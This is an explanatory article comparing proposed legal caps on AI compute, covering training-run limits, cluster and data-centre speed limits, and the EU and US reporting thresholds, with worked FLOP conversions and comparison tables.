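# Caps on the AI compute of a single company or country: how the proposals work

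## What a compute cap is and how compute is measured

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computing that anyone may use for artificial intelligence. In this field, "compute" means both computing work and the chips that do it. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties and policy plans that would impose a cap, mostly out of fear that somebody will build an AI system that humans cannot control. The drafts differ a good deal in what they limit, so two "compute caps" may have little in common beyond the unit of measurement.

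### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Most models first go through pre-training on huge collections of text or images. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce outputs, and it does not change the parameters.

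The distinction between changing a model's parameters and using them matters a lot for a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not answering questions, however many chips that uses.

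Inference, which means running a trained model, accounted for most AI compute as of 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model answers millions of people. The paper cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A rule that limits only training therefore leaves most AI computing unrestricted.

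### Why regulators count compute

Scher and colleagues propose limiting compute because it is an input a regulator can check before training starts. People who draft caps worry about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit that directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a prohibition on training has to apply before the training happens.

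Sastry and colleagues divide the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, with human talent needed for all three. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. Governments have a poor record of preventing this. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to quantify (citation counts are a crude guide even among scientists), and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control it.

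Chips are different because they are physical objects. While one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can exclude others. Chips are also expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip for AI, at about $500,000 in 2025. Large numbers of chips are difficult to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated from the specifications of a 20,000-chip machine Amazon had announced that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Very few firms can make these chips, and a single manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so a government that wants to know where new chips go has only a few factories to monitor.

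A cap on compute limits what AI systems can do only if compute affects capability. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, statistical regularities in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Developers have acted on these laws, and the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 350 million over 13 years, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues use. They also warn that compute is only a rough proxy, since a small specialised model may be dangerous. Better methods also get more capability out of the same number of operations, which is probably the most serious weakness of any cap set at a fixed number.

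Counting chips also doesn't show how much compute a particular model used. An inspector can count chips by walking through a building, but the size of a training run depends on what the chips did over a period of weeks. Regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures for this, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but their designers meant them for debugging, and an owner who wanted to cheat could tamper with them.

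### The units and how to convert them

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. It measures the total computation in a training run. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip, cluster or data centre. Chip makers confusingly write this speed as "FLOPS".

Speed is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits, so a chip that runs twice as fast counts as two. NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page.

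To get from speed to total, one multiplies. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that must report their training compute, gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the fraction of that peak that the chips reach on average. Take 16 H100s at full use. Their joint speed is 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. To reach 10^22 FLOP they need about 632,000 seconds, a little over a week. To reach 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times as much, they need two years.

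Those numbers of chips and operations come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, who would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and let groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents operate without monitoring. The conversion shows how the two provisions fit together. Someone with an unmonitored group could break the prohibition only by running it flat out for two years. Larger installations are another matter:

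| Chips, at full use | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so they don't reach the full use that the table assumes. The European Commission assumes 50% use in its worked examples, which doubles every time in the table. Training at lower precision shortens the times. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and both the Commission and Scher and colleagues count an 8-bit operation as a whole operation. A developer who trains in 8 bits at 50% use therefore needs one week for 10^22 FLOP, the same as in the table.

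A regulator can also estimate the total from the model, with no knowledge of the hardware. For many large language models the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training: each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

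Which compute counts toward the total is partly a matter of convention. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uses a model to write 100 training texts and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, unless the texts are publicly accessible. The developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger parent model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. Excluding the parent model's training is generous, since much of the smaller model's ability may come from the parent.

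The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30% of the figure a company reports. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 11.7 × 10^24, and so have crossed a threshold of 10^25 without knowing it. An error of that size does little harm when crossing the threshold means more paperwork, but it would be a more serious problem under a rule that makes the training run illegal.

### Hard caps and regulatory thresholds

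Some laws already set regulatory thresholds in FLOP, though news reports sometimes describe them as limits. A developer that exceeds a threshold takes on legal duties but can lawfully continue the activity, whereas a hard cap prohibits the activity above a set figure.

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The company may argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and if the Commission agrees, these extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also place a model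 below 10^25 FLOP in the same category if its capabilities or impact warrant it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their duties, but it cannot fine them for the size of a training run.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 training operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government for models above these thresholds.

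A second threshold in the order applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and with fast enough networking between the machines, had to report its location and computing power. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 12 days at full use. The order did not forbid building such a cluster or training such a model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

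The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues contains both sorts of rule and confusingly calls both thresholds. A developer needs approval from inspectors before starting a run above the "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP. Runs above the "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP are prohibited, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body may grant, so only this second threshold is a hard cap.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the European threshold and a small fraction of the American one, so neither would have applied to it. But under the draft treaty, a new training run of that size would be about three times the legal limit.

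### Fixed quantities, shares, and what a cap binds

All the figures so far are fixed quantities, which change only if someone amends the rule. A cap can also be a share of a total, such as a percentage of the world's AI compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and no company may own more than 10% of them. The limit is then 2 million. If the world's stock doubles, the limit rises to 4 million without any change to the law. If the stock shrinks because other owners scrap old chips, a company with exactly 2 million is in breach even though it has bought nothing. With a share cap, a regulator can't tell whether one company holds too much until someone has counted what everyone else holds.

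Caps also differ in what they apply to. A per-run cap limits the total FLOP for one training run or one model. A per-facility cap limits the computing speed or number of chips in one cluster or data centre. A per-entity cap limits all the compute that one company or country may hold or use, wherever it is and whatever its purpose.

The best-known treaty drafts cap the compute used in a single training run. Scher and colleagues' draft does this, and so does *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which limits the compute behind each AI system. "Global" in its title means that the rule would apply worldwide, not that it would cap the world's total computing.

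Proposals to limit an entity's total compute are much rarer than proposals to cap individual runs, and a per-run cap does not limit the total. A company with 100,000 H100s at full use could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and about 3,100 such runs in a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to approve each run, but every run would be within the cap, and the cap itself would not limit how many chips the company could own.

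## Caps on a single training run

Most proposals for a per-run cap combine a hard cap with a lower regulatory threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four specify compute levels, while the rest deal with inspection. The four hard caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the proposals differ in what counts toward the cap.

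### A ban on possession and use

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets the hard cap at 10^24 FLOP. States that joined would have to prohibit the development of any AI system above the cap, as well as its deployment, transfer, possession and use by soldiers or civilians. The draft borrows some principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

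Because the article covers "possession and use" and makes no exception for existing systems, a company would have to withdraw any model above the cap, and people who had downloaded a copy would have to delete it. This would have affected popular products from the start. Miotti (2025) describes 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT" in *Taking control*, a set of recommendations addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit.

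The treaty's lower number is 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two levels must show that they follow appropriate regulations and safeguards, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. This would cover a great many people, since a single H100 at full use reaches 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days. The European Commission's worked example of a small language model, which has 3.8 billion parameters, took 75 times that much compute to train. Because the duty covers users, a shop that runs such a model on its own computer would presumably have to show safeguards too.

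Miotti's recommendations to the summit are stricter about what a developer must prove to train a model between the two levels, though they give no figure for the lower level. Before training, the developer would have to give a regulator positive evidence that the model is safe. This might include evidence that the developer understands how the model reaches its conclusions, or a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to provide such evidence. If regulators insisted on it, nobody could train a model between the two levels, and the lower level would become the actual cap.

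The treaty draft also bans human-level AI, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Miotti defines this as AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". That definition may already cover ordinary commercial models. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wrote that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT had matched typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. If that is right, the ban would apply to systems trained with far less compute than the cap allows, and the cap would make little difference.

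A smaller problem is that Miotti's draft treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, whereas developers can train large models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The draft has no rule for converting between formats, so a developer could argue that an 8-bit training run contains hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues fix this in their later draft by counting either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

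### Counting everything behind an output

Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any single output of an AI system, not on training alone. When the essay appeared in March 2025, no one had used that much compute to train a model.

An appendix explains how to add this up. The count starts with an output, such as the answer to a question, and includes every computation that could have changed the answer if its result had been different. This includes the compute used to produce the answer, train the model and prepare its training data. If another model wrote some of that data, the compute behind that model counts too, and so on backwards. The count stops wherever a human has made a significant change to the input.

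The method gives quite different totals from a simple count of one training run. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the compute used for both the original model and the fine-tuning. The total for a small model trained to imitate a large one includes the large model's compute, which the European Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out.

The cap also covers combinations of models, which makes it much harder to get around by linking several permitted models together. Suppose a company has two unrelated models, each trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It may use either one alone, but it may not produce an answer to which both contribute, because the total would be at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, above the limit of 10^27. The compute used to produce an answer counts too, so a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP can use at most another 10^26 on any one answer.

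The rule would be hard to apply, though. Read strictly, it requires a developer who trains on web pages written by an earlier model to add that model's compute, but there is usually no record of who or what wrote a web page. The exception for human changes could also be abused. A company that wanted a lower total could pay people to edit machine-written training texts, then argue about whether the edits were significant.

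Below the cap, Aguirre would require developers to report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP. At first they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later they would have to attach a cryptographically certified compute total to each output.

In Aguirre's proposal, reporting a run is separate from getting permission for it. Whether a developer needs permission depends on three traits of the model: whether it works without much human oversight, whether it handles many kinds of task, and whether it matches human experts. If a model is strong in all three, a national authority must approve its safety and security plan before training. A model strong in two needs only registration, and a model strong in one needs nothing before training. Two runs of 10^26 FLOP could therefore face different rules. These traits are hard to judge before the model exists, which is why Scher and colleagues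 limit compute instead of capability.

*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, proposes the same two thresholds as part of a plan to deal with the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. The cap is a thousand times higher than the one in Miotti's 2023 treaty. Developers would also need a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little compute they use. Aguirre endorses the plan, but describes it as more centralised and thinks it would take even more political will, because all frontier AI development would go through one international body.

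Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a further hard cap, of 10^25 FLOP, to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That paper describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above an agreed size. A governing body would set the limits, and hardware would enforce them. The paper's discussion of thresholds mentions 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the later listing may well reflect what the group had in mind, but 10^25 FLOP is better treated as an illustration than as a drafted prohibition.

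### Approval before training starts

Scher and colleagues return to a hard cap of 10^24 FLOP for new training runs. Their draft has the most detailed procedure for runs below the cap, which need approval if they use 10^22 FLOP or more.

Suppose a company in California wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Before the run starts, the United States must report it to the treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff may examine the data under supervision, with a log of their access. If the company doesn't let them see enough, they can refuse the run for that reason alone.

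Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be at the training facility in person and approve the run in writing. Either side may refuse or demand changes. The agency also approves in advance a set of small modifications the company may make during training. It can ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages and at the end, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

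A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company's training run, and an American inspector could stop a Chinese one. The article doesn't restrict the grounds for doing so. Even fairly modest projects would need both approvals, including the Commission's example model, which used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute at which the European Union's extra duties begin.

Companies would also worry about their trade secrets. Inspectors are not allowed to take data or storage devices out of the building, but they can remember what they read, and the agency shares information about declared runs with both governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they accept the risk because neither country would trust the other's word that its runs were within the limits.

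Developers above 10^22 FLOP must also use only methods on a list that the agency maintains. The draft's definition of methods covers a model's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the selection and generation of training data, the way the work is spread across chips, and the training algorithm. It excludes prompting (changing the instructions given to a finished model) because that doesn't alter the parameters.

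A cap on FLOP doesn't stop people from developing better methods, so Scher and colleagues would prohibit some research into AI methods. The list helps inspectors enforce that prohibition. If they find an unfamiliar technique in the code for a proposed run, somebody has probably done prohibited research.

This would also delay legitimate improvements. A university group with a new optimiser could not use it in runs above 10^22 FLOP until the agency added it to the list. Below that level, the run would need no approval, but the restrictions on research might still apply to the group's work.

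The draft treaty also presumes that any developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation was trying to create artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Under this unusually severe presumption, a company that exceeded the cap while building a translation system, for example, could not defend itself by pointing to the system's harmless purpose.

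If asked beforehand, the agency may authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe. The draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. The agency may also grant such activities a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto these exceptions.

### Why older models need their own limit

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Many of them have open weights, so anyone can download their parameters. Miotti's treaty would make those copies illegal. Scher and colleagues' draft allows people to use them because they think preventing this isn't feasible, though they think people could be stopped from making large changes to the models.

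The ordinary cap of 10^24 FLOP can't sensibly limit further training of models that already exceed it. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the cap applied to each run separately, a developer could legally train this model with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the result would be well beyond what anyone could lawfully build from scratch. If the cap applied to the model's lifetime total instead, the model would already exceed it when the treaty took effect, and even a tiny adjustment would be illegal.

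Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and they count any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. For gpt-oss-120B, the limit is about 2% of the compute used to train it originally. A company could still adapt the model to its own documents or customers, but could not do another major round of training.

A recent example suggests that the limit would affect important work. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 about 4 × 10^24 in total. If these rounded estimates are roughly right, the additional training took several times 10^23 FLOP, and the limit would have prohibited it.

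It is unclear whether the post-training limit applies to new models. The draft defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, which includes the later stages of models started after the treaty takes effect. But the commentary says the limit is meant for models from before the treaty. For example, a new model might use 5 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, which keeps its total below 10^24. The reinforcement learning would be illegal under the draft's text but probably allowed under the commentary.

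Neither the definitions nor the article on training includes an explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, which a real treaty would need. Ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each come to 9 × 10^23, nine times the limit, though no single round exceeds it. Each round would need the inspectors' approval, and they could refuse once they saw the pattern. Rounds below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so the main obstacle to combining them is the speed of unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s at full use could complete eleven rounds of just under 10^22 FLOP each in about 80 days, for a total above 10^23 FLOP, compared with the two years they would need to reach the main cap.

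*A Narrow Path* instead bases its licence for modifying older models on whether the modification increases their capabilities. This could cover a modification that makes a model much more dangerous but uses too little compute to exceed a limit of 10^23 FLOP. However, a regulator can estimate the compute for a planned modification fairly well, while the effect on capabilities may be unclear until somebody has made the modification.

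### The levels compared

All levels in this table are in FLOP.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Duties begin at | Main duty between the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty draft | 10^24 | 10^21 | Show appropriate safeguards |
| Miotti, summit recommendations | 10^24 | No figure | Give evidence of safety |
| Aguirre | 10^27 behind any output | 10^25 | Report the compute |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Obtain a licence |
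| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | No figure | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues, training | 10^24 | 10^22 | Get US and Chinese approval; use listed techniques |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10^23 | 10^22 | Get US and Chinese approval; use listed techniques |

These proposals would treat DeepSeek-V3 very differently. Miotti's treaty would make it illegal to own a copy. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the model but ban training a new one of that size. Under Aguirre's plan and *A Narrow Path*, a developer could train another one without reaching the level at which duties based on training compute begin.

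### What a per-run cap leaves free

A per-run cap does not limit the number of training runs or chips. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, similarly limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons without limiting the number of tests.

Suppose one company has 1,000 H100s and another has a million, and both must stay within 10^24 FLOP per run. At full use, the smaller company needs 12 days for a run of the maximum size and can complete about 31 in a year. The larger company needs 17 minutes and can complete about 31,000. The larger company can't train a bigger model than its rival, but it can try thousands of variations, keep the best, and serve far more customers.

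Aguirre also expects that developers under a compute cap might specialise their models, spending half of each model's allowance on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. Such a model would have superhuman ability in its speciality and near-human ability elsewhere. Within the cap, a company with a thousand chips could build about 30 of these models a year at the maximum size, and a company with a million chips could build one for every profession and every large customer. Aguirre's rule would restrict how a company combined the models in a single output, but not how many it owned.

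How much the larger company gains from repeated attempts depends on whether the rules count the compute used on discarded models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model with different settings, at 10^23 FLOP each, and keeps the best. The 20 versions use 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Under Aguirre's method, if a human makes the choice, the 19 rejected versions don't count and the chosen model's total is 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues include large-scale searches over training settings in their definition of a training run, so inspectors could treat the 20 versions as one run at twice the legal limit. Miotti's treaty refers to the compute "required to develop" a system, and a lawyer could argue for either reading.

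A developer might also split one large run into smaller ones that each stay within the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this weakness in limits built into individual chips and describe a possible remedy, in which secure processors issue a digital receipt with each intermediate result. An inspector could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up all the operations. This would work for a single model trained in pieces but not for 20 separate models, because each has its own starting point and a total within the cap.

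The inspectors in the draft by Scher and colleagues could slow a large company, because they must attend and approve each training run above 10^22 FLOP. But the draft doesn't require them to consider the company's size. It allows large data centres to stay privately owned, and their owners may use the chips to run existing models as long as inspectors can monitor how the chips are used.

This freedom to run existing models rests on a judgement by Scher and colleagues in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. They accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI development, through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training. A per-run cap would not be enough in that case, because it does not limit the number of chips a company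 can devote to running its models.

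## Caps on a chip cluster or data centre

A limit on the speed of a cluster restricts training indirectly, because a slower cluster takes longer to get through the same number of operations. Turning round the European Commission's formula for training compute gives the time it needs:

time = total FLOP / (FLOP/s × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the cluster reaches. Take a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest total that *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would allow. A cluster with a speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents, finishes in 10^7 seconds at full use, which is about four months. A cluster a tenth as fast needs a little over three years. At 50% utilisation, the runs take nearly eight months and more than six years.

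A speed limit doesn't forbid the three-year run, but a developer would have good reasons not to start it. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, and training methods improve in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who waits a year and then trains for about 13 months will have an equally good model a year earlier than one who starts the three-year run today. A year of full use at 10^19 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so that speed limit works roughly like a per-run cap of that size. It would restrict the size of runs less under a treaty that also froze training methods, since waiting would then gain the developer nothing.

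A cap on cluster size also gives other governments more time to respond if a country breaks the rules. If a government expelled its inspectors and began a prohibited run of 10^27 FLOP, a cluster of a million H100s could finish in 12 days, while a cluster of 10,000 would need three years. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft is weak here because it allows very large clusters to remain. They write that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI.

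Keeping clusters small makes inspection harder because there are more of them to check. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s per building would spread a million H100s over about 100 buildings. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places, and their draft treaty lets its technical agency order a country to consolidate further.

### The 16-chip rule

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the agency and that inspectors can monitor. Countries have 120 days to comply after the treaty takes effect.

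The 16-chip limit applies only to unmonitored clusters, so it does not cap the size of a declared data centre, which may hold 100,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore list the figure among the levels that trigger monitoring, not among the prohibitions.

Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. One example in the draft is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100 chips. Those 24 chips are over the limit even if no cable connects them. Two such servers would be within the limit, since they hold exactly 16 chips. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so two companies with 12 H100s each on different floors of an office block might together have a cluster without knowing it.

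Internet connections outside data centres can't carry 25 gigabits per second, so the rule doesn't accidentally count people's computers in different towns as one cluster. But chips can train a model together over slower connections, so the definition also covers joint work at any bandwidth. If they lost no time to communication, twelve groups of 16 H100s, which would together cost about $6 million, could reach the treaty's hard cap in two months, while one group would need two years. The draft also forbids countries from breaking up a larger cluster to escape the rule, and from rotating unmonitored chips among sites.

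A cluster can exceed the limit through its memory as well as its speed. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, so eight chips with the H100's speed but twice its memory would reach it. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent illicit training across many small clusters. In the simplest form of such training, each cluster keeps a full copy of the model, so limiting each cluster's memory limits the model's size.

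The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise, and Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight, which would double all the training times. Few individuals own 16 H100s, but a lower limit would affect more people and force governments to search for clusters that are even harder to find.

A large data centre can stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inside a declared facility, the agency may restrict how fast the chips run, how precisely they calculate and how quickly they exchange data, if inspectors need these restrictions to tell permitted inference from prohibited training. The agency must have chips switched off if inspectors can't verify their use. It could in effect use these powers to set a speed limit for a particular data centre, but the draft gives no figure for such a limit.

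### A speed limit on a running system

Aguirre proposes a hard cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, but it applies to AI systems in operation, regardless of which data centres they run in. The worry is that a permitted model could still be dangerous if it ran extremely fast, or if many copies worked together as one system. Aguirre expects that such systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people.

To find a system's speed, a regulator divides the compute used to produce an output by the time since the previous output. If a system spends 10^19 FLOP on each decision and makes one decision per second, it runs at 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the limit. If it makes 20 decisions per second, it runs at twice the limit. Its operator could comply by slowing it down, without changing the model or getting rid of any chips.

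A company could therefore keep 300,000 H100s in one building, with a combined speed about three times the cap, if it used them for ten unrelated systems. But it could not lawfully spread one system over three buildings with 50,000 H100s each and run them all at full speed. The cap also doesn't limit the speed of training, so a developer with a cluster of 10^21 FLOP/s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 12 days and stay within both of Aguirre's caps.

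The rule is less clear for a popular chatbot, which may be holding a hundred thousand unrelated conversations at once. If a regulator measures each conversation separately, the speed is tiny. But Aguirre also suggests that the speed of a single model running steadily is roughly that of the whole cluster that runs it. By that measure, a chatbot could hit the cap merely by attracting customers. Measuring each conversation fits Aguirre's purpose better, since separate conversations don't add up to a faster mind, but a regulator would then need a way to check that the copies of the model were separate.

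Under Aguirre's proposal, chips with fast connections between them in a cluster that reaches 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. This is a regulatory threshold rather than a cap, because the supervisor can keep renewing permission for a cluster of any size.

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The tenfold difference probably comes from counting the B200's operations at lower precision. A speed limit needs a rule for precision, or the same cluster could be legal when measured in 16-bit arithmetic and illegal when measured in 4-bit. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent partly by Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

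### The levels in *A Narrow Path*

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* proposes a hard cap of 10^19 FLOP/s and a licence requirement starting at 10^17 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify whether these levels apply to a data centre, a cluster during training or a running system.

The lower level almost certainly applies to data centres. A policy brief from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes a "compute licence" for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100-equivalents. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The brief also proposes a licence for people who modify existing models, much like the one in *A Narrow Path*, so the figure probably means the same thing in both plans.

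The arithmetic suggests that the hard cap of 10^19 FLOP/s applies to clusters, because the speed levels seem to be there to back up the limits on training. A data centre just below the licensing speed would need about three years at full use to reach 10^25 FLOP, where a training run needs a licence. A cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s would need the same three years to reach the plan's per-run cap of 10^27 FLOP. This isn't proof, because Aguirre's levels are also evenly spaced, yet the upper one applies to running systems.

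Some existing data centres have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times what a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s per building would allow. Their owners would have to dismantle them or move most of the chips elsewhere. If the cap applied only to chips that train a model together, the owners could keep the chips in the same building and divide them into smaller groups.

The table compares these levels with the reporting rule in President Biden's revoked executive order. The last column shows how long a fully used cluster of the given speed would take to reach a total amount of computation that the same plan or order restricts or monitors.

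| Proposal | Speed, FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | What it applies to | Effect above that speed | Time to a total-FLOP level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Any set of AI chips | Declaration and monitoring | 2 years to 10^24 |
| *A Narrow Path*, lower level | 10^17 | 100 | Probably data centres and cloud providers | Licence | 3.2 years to 10^25 |
| Aguirre, lower level | 10^18 | 1,000 | Clusters with fast connections | Regular remote permission | 4 months to 10^25 |
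| *A Narrow Path*, upper level | 10^19 | 10,000 | Possibly clusters | Prohibition | 3.2 years to 10^27 |
| Aguirre, upper level | 10^20 | 101,000 | A running AI system | Prohibition | 4 months to 10^27 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 | 101,000 | A single data centre | Report to the government | 12 days to 10^26 |

### Limits on the connections between chips

A regulator could also try to build the limit into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that exchange data at full speed with a fixed number of approved partners but only very slowly with others. A group of 10,000 H100s, for instance, could not exceed about 10^19 FLOP/s, even in a building with ten such groups. The restriction would stay with the chips if somebody resold or smuggled them.

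Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would obstruct large training runs because the chips in a run must keep exchanging results. In a common arrangement, each group works through different examples, then the groups combine their proposed adjustments to the model before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, sending one 16-bit number per parameter means transferring 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. If the calculations for a step take ten seconds, the chips spend 86% of their time waiting. The cluster's theoretical peak speed is unchanged, but its utilisation is much lower.

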